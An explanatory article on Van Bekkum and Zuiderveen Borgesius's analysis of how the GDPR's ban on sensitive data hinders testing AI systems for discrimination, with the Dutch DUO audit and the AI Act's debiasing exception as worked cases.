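# Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius on using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by AI under the GDPR

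## Why testing an AI system for discrimination needs data that the GDPR restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on the use of data about identifiable people. With some exceptions, it bans the use of sensitive data, which includes data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. EU law also forbids discrimination on most of these grounds, whether a person or a computer system makes the decision. The two sets of rules can conflict when an organisation uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people. To find out whether its system treats an ethnic group worse than others, the organisation usually has to know who belongs to that group.

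The Dutch legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius have analysed this conflict in detail. Van Bekkum was a doctoral researcher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, studying the discrimination risks of AI in insurance, and Zuiderveen Borgesius is professor of ICT and law there. *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023) examines whether the GDPR's rules on sensitive data hinder the prevention of discrimination by AI, and the arguments for and against a new exception to the ban. It was posted as a preprint in 2022, published in Computer Law & Security Review a year later, and included as the third chapter of the dissertation that Van Bekkum defended in May 2026.

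Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the GDPR hinders the use of sensitive data to prevent discrimination by AI in most circumstances. The EU has since adopted an exception in its 2024 AI Act and replaced it with a wider one in 2026.

### How a system discriminates without seeing ethnicity

The AI systems at issue here learn from past cases. If a company trains a system on the decisions of recruiters who used to turn down women, the system can reproduce that pattern even if nobody at the company noticed it. Amazon reportedly had this problem with a recruitment system, which it abandoned before using it for real decisions.

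Deleting the column that records gender or ethnicity does not prevent discrimination, because other attributes carry the same information. For example, people of the same ethnicity often live near each other, so a system that rejects certain postal codes may reject most members of an ethnic group. An attribute that seems neutral but correlates with a legally protected characteristic is called a proxy. *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2026) describes a case that the news organisation ProPublica uncovered in the United States in 2015. The Princeton Review, a tutoring company, set the price of an online course only by ZIP code, from $6,600 to $8,400. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price.

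Proxies are harder to spot when they work in combination. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, give the example of a Dutch education agency whose system relied on age, type of education and distance, none of which obviously indicates ethnicity. They describe checking for proxies by trying to predict ethnicity from the three attributes, singly and together. If the prediction succeeds, the attributes can act as a proxy for ethnicity. But this check requires knowing the ethnicity of at least a sample of people.

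Deleting a sensitive attribute from the training data can do little to reduce discrimination. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tested this by training several common algorithms to predict income from the Adult data set, a standard collection of American census records, with and without the gender variable. Removing the variable barely changed the models' accuracy or the gap in outcomes between men and women. The experiment covered only one data set and one characteristic, and less of the gap will persist where the remaining attributes are worse at predicting the deleted one.

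Regression, the simplest kind of predictive model, makes the mechanism exact. Suppose that past salaries followed the rule y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e. Here y is salary, x is years of education, s is 1 for members of an ethnic minority and 0 for everybody else, and e is random noise. A negative β means that employers paid the minority less for the same education. An analyst who leaves out s and fits salary to education alone gets, on average, a slope of

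b₁ + β · Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

in place of b₁. The extra term disappears only if past pay was fair (β = 0) or if education and ethnicity are uncorrelated. To put numbers on it, let b₁ be €1,000 per year of education and β be −€5,000, and let the minority's share fall by 10 percentage points with each extra year of education. The fitted slope is then 1,000 + (−5,000 × −0.1) = €1,500. A third of what the model appears to pay for education is the old penalty on ethnicity in another form.

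If the data include s, the analyst can estimate the penalty separately and leave it out when the model makes decisions. Žliobaitė (2015) also argues, in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, that a learning algorithm cannot actively control discrimination without the protected characteristic, but that the finished model does not need it as an input. So developers need the data during development and testing, and a rule against using ethnicity in the decision itself can stay in place.

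### The hiring example

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius build their argument around an example about a job vacancy. Thousands of people apply, half of them with an immigrant background. An AI system selects the fifty best letters, using attributes such as the applicant's school and courses. None of the fifty is from an applicant with an immigrant background.

If selection had nothing to do with background, each person picked would have about an even chance of having an immigrant background. The probability that all fifty picks miss the group would then be about 0.5⁵⁰, or roughly 9 in 10¹⁶, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Real audits will seldom be this easy. A list with twenty or fewer such applicants out of fifty would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the organisation would need records from more hiring rounds to distinguish bias from chance.

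Testing whether an AI system discriminates against applicants with an immigrant background requires knowing their share of all applicants and their share of those selected. An organisation that does not know its applicants' backgrounds cannot calculate either share, and may not even notice that there is something to investigate.

The tiny probability rules out a selection unrelated to background, but it does not prove that the organisation broke the law, because the applicants may have differed in a qualification that the job requires. Whether such a difference is a defence depends on how EU law defines discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers ethnicity, distinguishes two forms of it.

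Direct discrimination occurs when an organisation treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. An AI system would discriminate directly if a programmer had instructed it to reject everyone of a given ethnicity. The law allows only a few narrow exceptions. For instance, a theatre may look for a black actor to play Othello.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts people of a certain ethnicity at a particular disadvantage. The practice is unlawful unless the organisation can justify it objectively, by showing a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary to reach it. Zuiderveen Borgesius applies this test to the tutoring prices as if EU law governed them. Pricing by postal code looks neutral but harms an ethnic group. A judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim. Whether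 the pricing is proportionate depends on the product and the size of the price difference.

The same goes for the fifty letters. The organisation may have a justification if the system favoured a course that the work requires, but its case looks much weaker if the course was merely common among earlier hires. Finding out which is true requires comparing the groups' applications attribute by attribute, again with data on background.

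Neither form of discrimination requires intent. An organisation is liable for indirect discrimination even if it did not know that its system was discriminating, and it may be unable to check.

### What Article 9 forbids

Article 9(1) of the GDPR bans the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" means practically anything one can do with data, from collecting to deleting them.

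The ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination. In 1973, the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, recommended that "information which might lead to unfair discrimination should not be recorded". A clerk who does not know an applicant's religion cannot hold it against them. But withholding such information is much less effective with an AI system that can infer religion or ethnicity from many other attributes.

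The list of sensitive data partly overlaps with the list of protected characteristics. Ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation are on both lists, and the 2023 article deals only with these four. Age and gender are protected characteristics but not sensitive data, so an organisation testing for bias against women or older people normally has to follow only the GDPR's ordinary rules. However, a broad reading of "health", "genetic" or "biometric" data could bring age and gender under the ban in some circumstances. Political opinions, trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data are sensitive, but the EU's non-discrimination directives do not protect them.

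Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that an organisation cannot get round the ban by guessing ethnicity from names or addresses instead of asking people, because Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" ethnicity, which includes inferences. In the Dutch version of the article, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), they also cite an August 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on a Lithuanian rule about publishing officials' declarations of interests. The Court held that a partner's name can count as sensitive data because it may indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation.

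It is still not always clear when a proxy counts as sensitive data. A postal code, for example, does not become sensitive in every file that contains one. Papageorgiou, of Leibniz University Hannover, has examined the legal status of the proxies and inferred data that developers use to test for fairness when they lack the actual sensitive data. But if the whole purpose of an inference is to sort applicants by ethnicity, it is hard to see how the organisation could avoid the ban.

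### The exceptions, one by one

Article 9(2) lists the exceptions to the ban. Five of them might help an organisation that wants to audit an AI system: explicit consent, employment and social security law, legal claims, substantial public interest, and research or statistics. Commentators on the GDPR say that all of them should be interpreted narrowly.

The ban on using sensitive data does not apply when people explicitly consent to a specified use. Their consent must be informed and given through a clear affirmative act, which excludes opt-out schemes. It must also be free, which is a problem in recruitment. The GDPR's preamble does not regard consent as free when people cannot refuse "without detriment", or when there is a clear imbalance of power. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national privacy regulators cooperate, considers consent a problematic basis for employers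 who use data about "current or future employees". Applicants asked about their ethnicity may well fear that they won't get the job if they don't answer, so their consent is generally invalid even if they seem to give it willingly.

An organisation could wait until it has filled the position and then ask the rejected applicants about their ethnicity, religion or sexual preferences, since answering could no longer hurt their chances. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that organisations may find it awkward to ask such questions, and that the sample is no longer representative if too many people refuse to answer.

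The distortion can be large. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, half of them with an immigrant background, and that the system selects 70 people without such a background and 30 with one. The true selection rates are 14% and 6%. Now suppose that 80% of the rejected applicants without an immigrant background answer the later question, but only 40% of those with one do. Even if the organisation knows the background of everyone it selected, the selection rates in its sample are about 17% and 14%, a much smaller gap. The organisation may not know those backgrounds either, since the people it selected may now be its employees, whose consent is suspect for the same reason as before.

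Consent can work where no such dependency exists, and Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not dismiss it altogether. But *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, their summary for privacy professionals, describes valid consent as close to impossible in many cases.

The GDPR's ban on using sensitive data does not apply when someone needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception covers concrete proceedings. According to the standard commentary, it does not cover processing data in anticipation of a dispute when nobody has filed a claim and none is imminent. A company therefore cannot rely on it to collect the ethnicity of thousands of applicants for an audit meant to prevent future lawsuits.

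The GDPR's exception for employment and social security law could be relevant to hiring systems because it allows processing that is necessary for obligations and rights in the field of employment. But it applies only where EU law, national law or a collective agreement under national law authorises the processing. Dutch law, for example, lets employers use health data to help sick employees return to work. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no EU or national law that authorised the use of sensitive data to audit AI systems. They do not explore whether a collective agreement could authorise it, which might in principle be possible where national law leaves room for it.

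The GDPR's exceptions for substantial public interest and for research or statistics both require a basis in EU or national law. Organisations therefore cannot rely on them until legislators pass such a law, even though fighting discrimination very probably counts as a substantial public interest and an audit is in some sense a statistical exercise. When the article appeared, no such law was in force anywhere in the EU. The United Kingdom had adopted one, but it was no longer a member.

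In the typical hiring case, the conditions for the consent and legal claims exceptions aren't met. The other three exceptions each require a further law, and none had been passed.

Even if the ban on using sensitive data were lifted, an organisation would still need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it does for any use of personal data. For a private organisation, the most plausible basis is its "legitimate interest", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023, in a German case about an employee's health data, that an exception under Article 9 does not replace a legal basis under Article 6.

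### The dispute with equality-law scholars

Several specialists in non-discrimination law had taken a more relaxed view. Katayoun Alidadi, writing in the European Equality Law Review (2017), saw a need to "myth bust" the notion that data protection law is an obstacle to equality data (data on how different groups fare). Farkas, in a report for the European Commission (2017), found that no member state completely bans collecting ethnic data. Even France, often cited as the country with a total ban, allows some collection. Makkonen expected explicit consent to become the most common ground for using sensitive data.

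The view also has support outside universities. *Equality Data*, from the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), holds that EU law permits such collection if people provide the data voluntarily and the collector respects data protection standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Workplace Discrimination and Equal Opportunity* treats it as a myth that the GDPR prohibits diversity monitoring at work.

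Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that they found no detailed argument for this position in the literature, and that examining the exceptions one by one leads to the opposite conclusion. On the law as it stood in 2023, they seem to have the stronger argument. It is true that there is "no absolute prohibition", but a prohibition with exceptions can still apply in nearly every case where a company audits its recruitment software. The Future of Privacy Forum itself notes that the GDPR leaves it largely to member states to create legal bases for using such data, which is very close to their view. A remark in Farkas's report also supports them: collecting, without consent, data that may reveal ethnicity through the usual proxies violates data protection rules.

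Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different activities. The equality-law scholars are mostly thinking of censuses, surveys and workforce statistics, where people can answer voluntarily or anonymously. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so a company could send all its applicants an anonymous form asking about their background and whether they got through. This would give it a rough count of how many applicants from each background got through, though some people might again refuse to answer. But the company could not link the answers to the application letters, so it could not trace which attribute was acting as the proxy.

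Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's claim that no suitable law existed is less secure than their other claims. They make it to the best of their knowledge and concede that Finland may be an exception. Finnish law requires all authorities, employers and education providers to assess how far they achieve equality, and Farkas mentions a related duty for public bodies in Ireland. Lawyers read the exceptions narrowly, so it is doubtful that a general duty of this kind authorises an employer to record every applicant's ethnicity to test an algorithm, but the article does not settle the question.

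Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also cite the drafting history. In 2013 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that the future GDPR should "make explicit" that organisations may collect sensitive data to combat discrimination, but the legislator did not adopt the suggestion. They read this episode as a sign that the draft did not allow such collection. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the agency may have believed that the draft already allowed it implicitly.

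Later work and case law have mostly strengthened their conclusion. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) likewise finds that the conditions for using sensitive data will probably rarely be met in recruitment, and that the ban may be a problem where such data are strictly necessary to detect discrimination. In October 2024 the Court of Justice again read Article 9 broadly, treating customers' online orders of pharmacy medicines as health data even when the medicines need no prescription. The 2024 AI Act, however, changed the law by adding an exception. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe it as a specification of the GDPR's clause on substantial public interest, which makes it the kind of law they had found missing.

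## The arguments for and against a new exception

By 2023, some jurisdictions outside the EU allowed organisations to use sensitive data to fight discrimination. The United Kingdom does so in its Data Protection Act of 2018, which builds on the GDPR's clause on substantial public interest. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found comparable exceptions in Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa. Some of these laws, such as Sint Maarten's from 2010 and Ghana's from 2012, predate most of the debate about discrimination by AI.

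In 2013, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that the GDPR permit the use of sensitive data to counter discrimination, but the EU did not follow the suggestion. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote a 2020 statement to parliament in which the Dutch Minister for Legal Protection announced that the cabinet intended to permit the use of sensitive data in developing algorithmic models. The permission would cover certain specific cases, and only as far as necessary to counter discrimination. The Netherlands had no such law when they wrote their paper.

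### What an exception would make possible

The main argument for an exception is that organisations can test their AI systems for discrimination if they know their applicants' ethnicity, and then correct the systems or stop using them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this argument "rather strong". They add that equality bodies, the authorities that oversee non-discrimination law, could check employers more easily if employers recorded the ethnicity of all staff and applicants. Researchers could run tests too, but only if organisations shared their data.

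These benefits require different amounts of data. A regulator who wants to inspect any employer at any time needs a permanent record of everybody, while a company can test its own system with a sample. For the earlier example of a system that selects 14% of applicants without an immigrant background and 6% of those with one, a random sample of about 220 people from each group gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap half as large requires about four times as many people. The argument for an exception is therefore much stronger for occasional samples than for permanent registration.

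An exception would also not guarantee that organisations get the data, because people can still refuse to answer. In slides for the French privacy regulator CNIL, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius left open whether organisations should rely on voluntary answers or infer the data. Inferred data contain errors, and voluntary answers again raise the problem of unrepresentative samples.

The other argument in favour is that people may trust an organisation more if they know it tests its systems for discrimination. But they may equally trust it more if it does not collect data on their religion or ethnicity. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention both arguments and find neither strong. They cite no evidence of how people would react, so the two arguments roughly cancel out.

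### The objections and the replies to them

The most basic objection to a new exception is that storing sensitive data is itself harmful, whatever happens to the data afterwards. Many people feel uneasy when an organisation keeps a file on their ethnicity or sexual orientation, even if nobody ever opens it. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights holds that "the mere storing" of data about someone's private life interferes with the right to privacy, and the EU's Court of Justice takes much the same view.

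However, both courts accept an interference if it has a basis in law and is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and preventing discrimination is such an aim. Lawmakers must therefore justify an exception and keep it narrow, but the objection doesn't rule one out.

Stored data can also leak or be used for new purposes. A company that holds data on its customers' sexual orientation could use the data for personalised marketing, and the police could demand access. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius give an extreme example from the German occupation of the Netherlands. The Dutch population register included each person's religion and ethnicity, and IBM machines made it easy to list, for example, all Jewish people in Amsterdam. They also cite Seltzer and Anderson, who list ten cases in which population data facilitated human rights abuses.

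The best reply is that an audit can use a sample without names instead of a population register. If the organisation deletes the sample after the test, it is far less useful to a thief or a hostile government. But this protection depends on the organisation actually deleting the data, and legal safeguards would not have stopped an occupying power.

A further worry is that, if the exception is too wide, organisations could collect sensitive data on a large scale under the pretext of fighting discrimination. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses raised this problem in *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report for the campaign group European Digital Rights. They warn that policies promoting de-biasing may encourage more data collection about "exactly those populations who may be vulnerable to surveillance".

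Lawmakers can reduce this risk by restricting who may use the exception, for which systems and for how long. The majority would also share some of this risk, because a test compares groups and the organisation therefore needs data on both. But a leaked list of people's religions will usually harm a small religious minority much more than the majority, so Balayn and Gürses are right that the people the exception is meant to protect would also bear most of its risks.

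The last objection is that the data may not help much. An organisation may need ethnicity data to build a fair system for some task and still be unable to build one. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite interview studies from 2019 and 2021 in which many practitioners said they had no infrastructure for collecting accurate sensitive data. Some data came from another party or had been used for another purpose, and practitioners did not always know which groups to examine. Balayn and Gürses add a more fundamental criticism, that de-biasing techniques treat fairness as a statistical property and ignore what the people affected by a system need.

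Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore doubted in 2023 whether an exception was justified yet, and expected the case for one to grow as the techniques improved. This objection seems weaker than the others, because an organisation that finds discrimination but cannot repair the system can still switch it off. Waiting for better methods is also somewhat circular, since researchers need real data to develop them. Sebastiaan Berendsen and Emma Beauxis-Aussalet of VU Amsterdam make this point in *Fairness versus Privacy*. Most research on fairness, they note, uses data sets with little practical context, so little is known about how the methods perform in real organisations.

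Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that there are valid arguments for and against a new exception, and that the balance between them is a political decision. In the Dutch version, they add that academics should not make this choice because it needs democratic legitimacy. They also reject describing the problem as privacy against non-discrimination. The ban on using sensitive data is itself partly meant to prevent discrimination, so the two sides are partly arguing about how best to protect the same people.

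Most of the serious objections concern the organisation that holds the data. They would be much weaker if someone could test an AI system for discrimination without giving the organisation a record of each person's ethnicity.

### Synthetic data and a trusted third party

One possible safeguard is synthetic data. A developer fits a statistical model to real records and draws artificial records from it. Ideally, the artificial records have the same mix of ethnicity, education and postal codes as the real ones, but none describes a real person. The developer can then delete the originals and keep the synthetic set for later tests.

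Synthetic data shorten the storage period but do not remove the need for an exception, because the developer still has to collect real sensitive data first. How well synthetic data work is also disputed. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), who found that the gain in privacy varies greatly and the loss of usefulness is hard to predict.

Small groups illustrate the trade-off between privacy and accuracy in synthetic data. Suppose a data set contains only four people of a certain ethnicity who took a certain course. If the model reproduces their records closely, someone who knows them may recognise them in the synthetic data. If it blurs those records too much, the link between the course and their ethnicity is lost, and the audit will miss the proxy it was supposed to find.

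Alternatively, a trusted third party could hold the data and run the test. The organisation would supply its system or its decisions and get back only the results. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest national statistics offices for this role because these offices have long collected sensitive data on a large scale. A supervisory authority could also appoint trustworthy researchers and give them access.

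Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, can add protection. It lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs, so the statistics office would not see the company's model and the company would not see anyone's ethnicity. It is complex to set up and slows the calculations. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius were unsure whether third-party custody would be practical or affordable. The Netherlands tried a version of it a year after their article appeared.

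### The audit of the Dutch student-finance agency

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile added up points for type of education, age and distance from the parental home, giving each student a score from 0 to 180. Staff then picked students from the lists by hand for home visits. The profile was a fixed rule, not a learning system, but testing it for discrimination raises the same problem.

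In 2023 journalists reported that a group of lawyers had assisted 376 students in these cases, and that 367 of those students had a migration background. DUO then asked Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to investigate.

To check whether the three factors act as a proxy, an auditor compares the make-up of each category with that of the whole population. If 22% of all grant recipients have a non-European background, and the share is also about 22% at every distance from the parental home, distance does not predict background. The more the share varies with distance, the better distance predicts background. The auditor then repeats the comparison for combinations of factors.

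The auditor needs figures on the relevant group. Van Bekkum (2025) notes in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that public statistics on ethnicity by postal code would probably not have worked for DUO, because they describe all residents rather than the students who received a grant.

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first report on the case, had no data on students' origins. The auditors instead tested whether the profile had a sound basis, using two random samples of 387 and 293 students whom DUO had checked regardless of their scores. They found no consistent statistical link between misuse of the grant and age or type of education, but some distance categories did show a link.

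They also compared students' risk scores with their chances of a home visit in 2014. Students with the same postal code as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. The staff who selected students by hand had evidently widened the disparity, probably because their work instructions told them to look for students living near their parents.

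An audit without sensitive data can therefore reveal quite a lot. The first report provided evidence on whether DUO could justify its profile. But the auditors could not measure the disadvantage to students with a migration background, and a finding of indirect discrimination also requires evidence of that disadvantage.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the missing figures in May 2024. It calculated the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients and gave DUO and the auditors only 1,401 group totals. It rounded the numbers to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Nobody at DUO or Algorithm Audit learned the origin of any student.

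The results are in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). It defines students with a non-European background as those born outside Europe or with a parent born there. In 2014 they made up 22% of recipients but 63% of the 2,810 students selected for a check. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk classification from the profile;
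- 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check;
- 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found nothing wrong.

The figures also show which factors acted as proxies. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63% of students had a non-European background, against 13% at universities. The share was over 40% among students living within a kilometre of their parents (but not at the same postal code), and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. The profile gave extra points for vocational education and short distances, so both factors tended to raise the scores of students with a non-European background. Age slightly lowered their scores, because they were older on average and the profile gave more points to younger students. Without data on origin, an auditor could easily have misjudged the effect of age.

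The disparity arose mainly in the manual selection by staff, not in the profile. Among students the profile had classified as high-risk in 2014, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be classified as high-risk, but 3.6 times as likely to be selected for a check. The 0.9 is partly because many students born outside Europe had parents without a known address, and the profile put them in a separate "unknown" category. Apart from that category, the profile still assigned more risk to students with a non-European background in 2019. But a test of the profile alone would have missed the larger disparity in the manual selection. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials had caused that disparity, but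 did not investigate the cause further.

The education minister had apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before these figures existed. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), he wrote to parliament that the new study suggested the bias "was even more pronounced than we thought". The government then announced €61 million in compensation. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the Dutch data protection authority later held that DUO had no objective justification for its distinctions and had therefore used the students' data without a valid legal basis.

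### How far the DUO model reaches

The DUO audit shows that third-party custody can work. A statistics office measured discrimination among hundreds of thousands of people without giving their individual data to the organisation under investigation. The office already had the information, so no new database was necessary. This arrangement answers much of the objection about pretexts, but not the objection about population registers, since a statistics office is the kind of institution that holds such registers.

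The DUO case was easier than most because DUO is a public body under political pressure to cooperate and its profile had only three factors. Four types of education, five age groups and nine distance categories give 180 possible combinations, most with enough students for the office to publish figures on them. A recruitment system with only twenty yes-or-no attributes has more than a million combinations, so nearly all groups would be too small. The office could still report how often the system rejects each ethnic group, but it would have to search for proxies itself.

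The office can also only test for characteristics it records. Statistics Netherlands used countries of birth, a rough substitute for ethnicity. It does not record the origin of immigrants' grandchildren, so the audit counted them as Dutch. Testing for discrimination based on religion or sexual orientation would require other data.

The auditors could not establish whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, because DUO had checked them so much more than other students. The random samples could not settle the question either, because they included only about 25 students who had misused the grant, under 4% of cases.

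Some people conclude from such cases that governments should give up profiling rather than try to de-bias it. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch commission on discrimination and racism recommended ending data-driven profiling in public services. Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the minister scrapped DUO's profile and initially had DUO select students at random instead. Random checks avoid the problem of proxies, but they find much less misuse per visit. In 2014, DUO's process detected misuse in 39% of the checks, compared with 3.6% in the random sample.

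### Searching for bias without knowing the groups

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a method on the DUO data that looks for disadvantaged groups without using data on anyone's origin. The algorithm starts with all students in one cluster. It then repeatedly takes the cluster in which students' risk classification (high-risk or not) varies most and splits it into two clusters of students with similar characteristics.

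A search like this will always find some cluster that does worse than average, if only by chance. To reduce the risk of false alarms, Holstege and colleagues set aside 20% of the data, checked the differences on those students and corrected for the number of comparisons.

For 2014, the method divided 214,599 students into three clusters. In the worst-affected cluster, half of the students counted as high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. These students were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. Holstege and colleagues then used the group totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate that about 41% of the students in the worst-affected cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

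The match is encouraging, but DUO was an easy test. The algorithm formed clusters from the same three characteristics that the profile used to calculate its scores, so anyone who had read the profile's rule could have roughly predicted the clusters. The method should be more useful for a learning system with hundreds of attributes, where nobody can read the rule directly. But it might fail there if the system disadvantages an ethnic group through many small effects that do not form a distinct cluster.

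The clusters show that the profile treated vocational students living near their parents differently, which is not in itself illegal, but the clusters alone reveal nothing about ethnicity. The researchers needed official statistics to establish that a disproportionate number of the students in this group had a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination and present it as a starting point for experts. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet expect such alternatives to reduce but not eliminate auditors' need for sensitive data, because somebody has to check against real data whether the methods work.

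## Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act: what it allowed and where it stopped

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act with an exception to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data. The exception would let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data as far as strictly necessary for "bias monitoring, detection and correction". A provider is a party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems are those the AI Act regulates most strictly, such as systems for selecting job applicants or assessing who can get a loan.

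The proposal required "appropriate safeguards" but gave only examples, such as technical limits on re-use, state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2023 that this seemed to let providers choose their own safeguards. They also quoted Balayn and Gürses, who complained that the Commission had not considered the risks to the groups it wanted to protect. But they thought other lawmakers could copy the proposal in covering only high-risk systems.

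The European Parliament then considered stricter safeguards. In the Dutch version of their article, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list several, including access controls, a ban on sharing with third parties and a limit on how long providers may keep the data. These became conditions in the AI Act that the EU adopted in June 2024. The lawmakers also dropped the word "monitoring", so the adopted exception covered only the detection and correction of bias.

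In *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum commented on the nearly final text in early 2024. They found it considerably better than the Commission's draft because it was narrower and had more safeguards.

Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the exception in July, before any court could interpret it. The analyses below therefore rest on the text and on rulings about other laws.

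### The duty and the six conditions

The exception in Article 10(5) was meant to help providers fulfil a duty in the same article. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data sets for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10(2)(g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The duty covers the training data from which a system learns, the validation data that developers use to adjust it and the testing data that they use to measure its performance.

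Article 10(5) let providers use sensitive data for this purpose, relying on the GDPR's clause on substantial public interest. For example, a bank that develops its own system for assessing mortgage applicants could have used data on ethnicity to look for bias, if it met six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- (b) The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
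- (c) Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider strictly controls and documents their access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider's records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

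*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these conditions into practical questions for developers of recruitment systems. Do the logs record every access to the sensitive data, so that the provider can detect unauthorised viewing? Is there a written procedure for deleting the data? Has the provider recorded exactly which bias it was looking for?

In a 2025 article that he wrote alone, van Bekkum points out that conditions (b) to (f) largely repeat existing GDPR principles. On condition (a), he argues that providers could also have used the exception to collect the real data from which they generate synthetic data.

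Condition (d) ruled out platforms for sharing sensitive data. Van Bekkum thinks a provider could still have received anonymised data from a body that had collected them lawfully, such as a statistics office. The DUO audit, in which Statistics Netherlands released only group totals, therefore seems compatible with the condition. But read literally, condition (d) would have stopped a provider from showing individual records to an outside auditor, which would have protected the data but made independent checks harder.

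All other GDPR rules continued to apply, including the rule that personal data must be accurate. Accuracy has no obvious meaning for ethnicity, because an organisation can ask people how they identify or classify them by fixed criteria such as country of birth, and the two methods can give different answers. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single criterion cannot determine someone's ethnic origin. Van Bekkum considers both methods compatible with human rights but knows of no established best practice.

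### The test of strict necessity

Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" through the Court's rulings on the right to data protection. In the 2010 Schecke case, the Court reviewed EU rules that required governments to publish the names of farm subsidy recipients. It found publication unnecessary for individuals because less intrusive measures could also have served transparency. A measure is therefore necessary only if no less intrusive measure would work.

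In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court struck down a directive that made telecom companies store data about practically everybody's communications. It held that the directive lacked precise rules to limit the interference to what was strictly necessary. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider has to define its aim precisely and tailor its use of sensitive data to that aim.

A company that collects ethnicity data "to make our system fair" would probably fail this test. It would have a better case if it wanted to find out whether past hiring decisions in its training data disadvantaged equally qualified applicants with an immigrant background. It would also have to use a sample if that is enough. If about 220 people from each group can reveal the suspected gap, the company can hardly justify recording every applicant's ethnicity. It should also delete the data quickly, since the risk of a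 leak grows with time.

Van Bekkum expects providers to struggle to meet the test, because methods for preventing discrimination are still immature and the AI Act does not explain how bias relates to discrimination. A provider may be able to show that it needs ethnicity data to measure a difference between groups, but find it harder to show that removing the difference will prevent discrimination.

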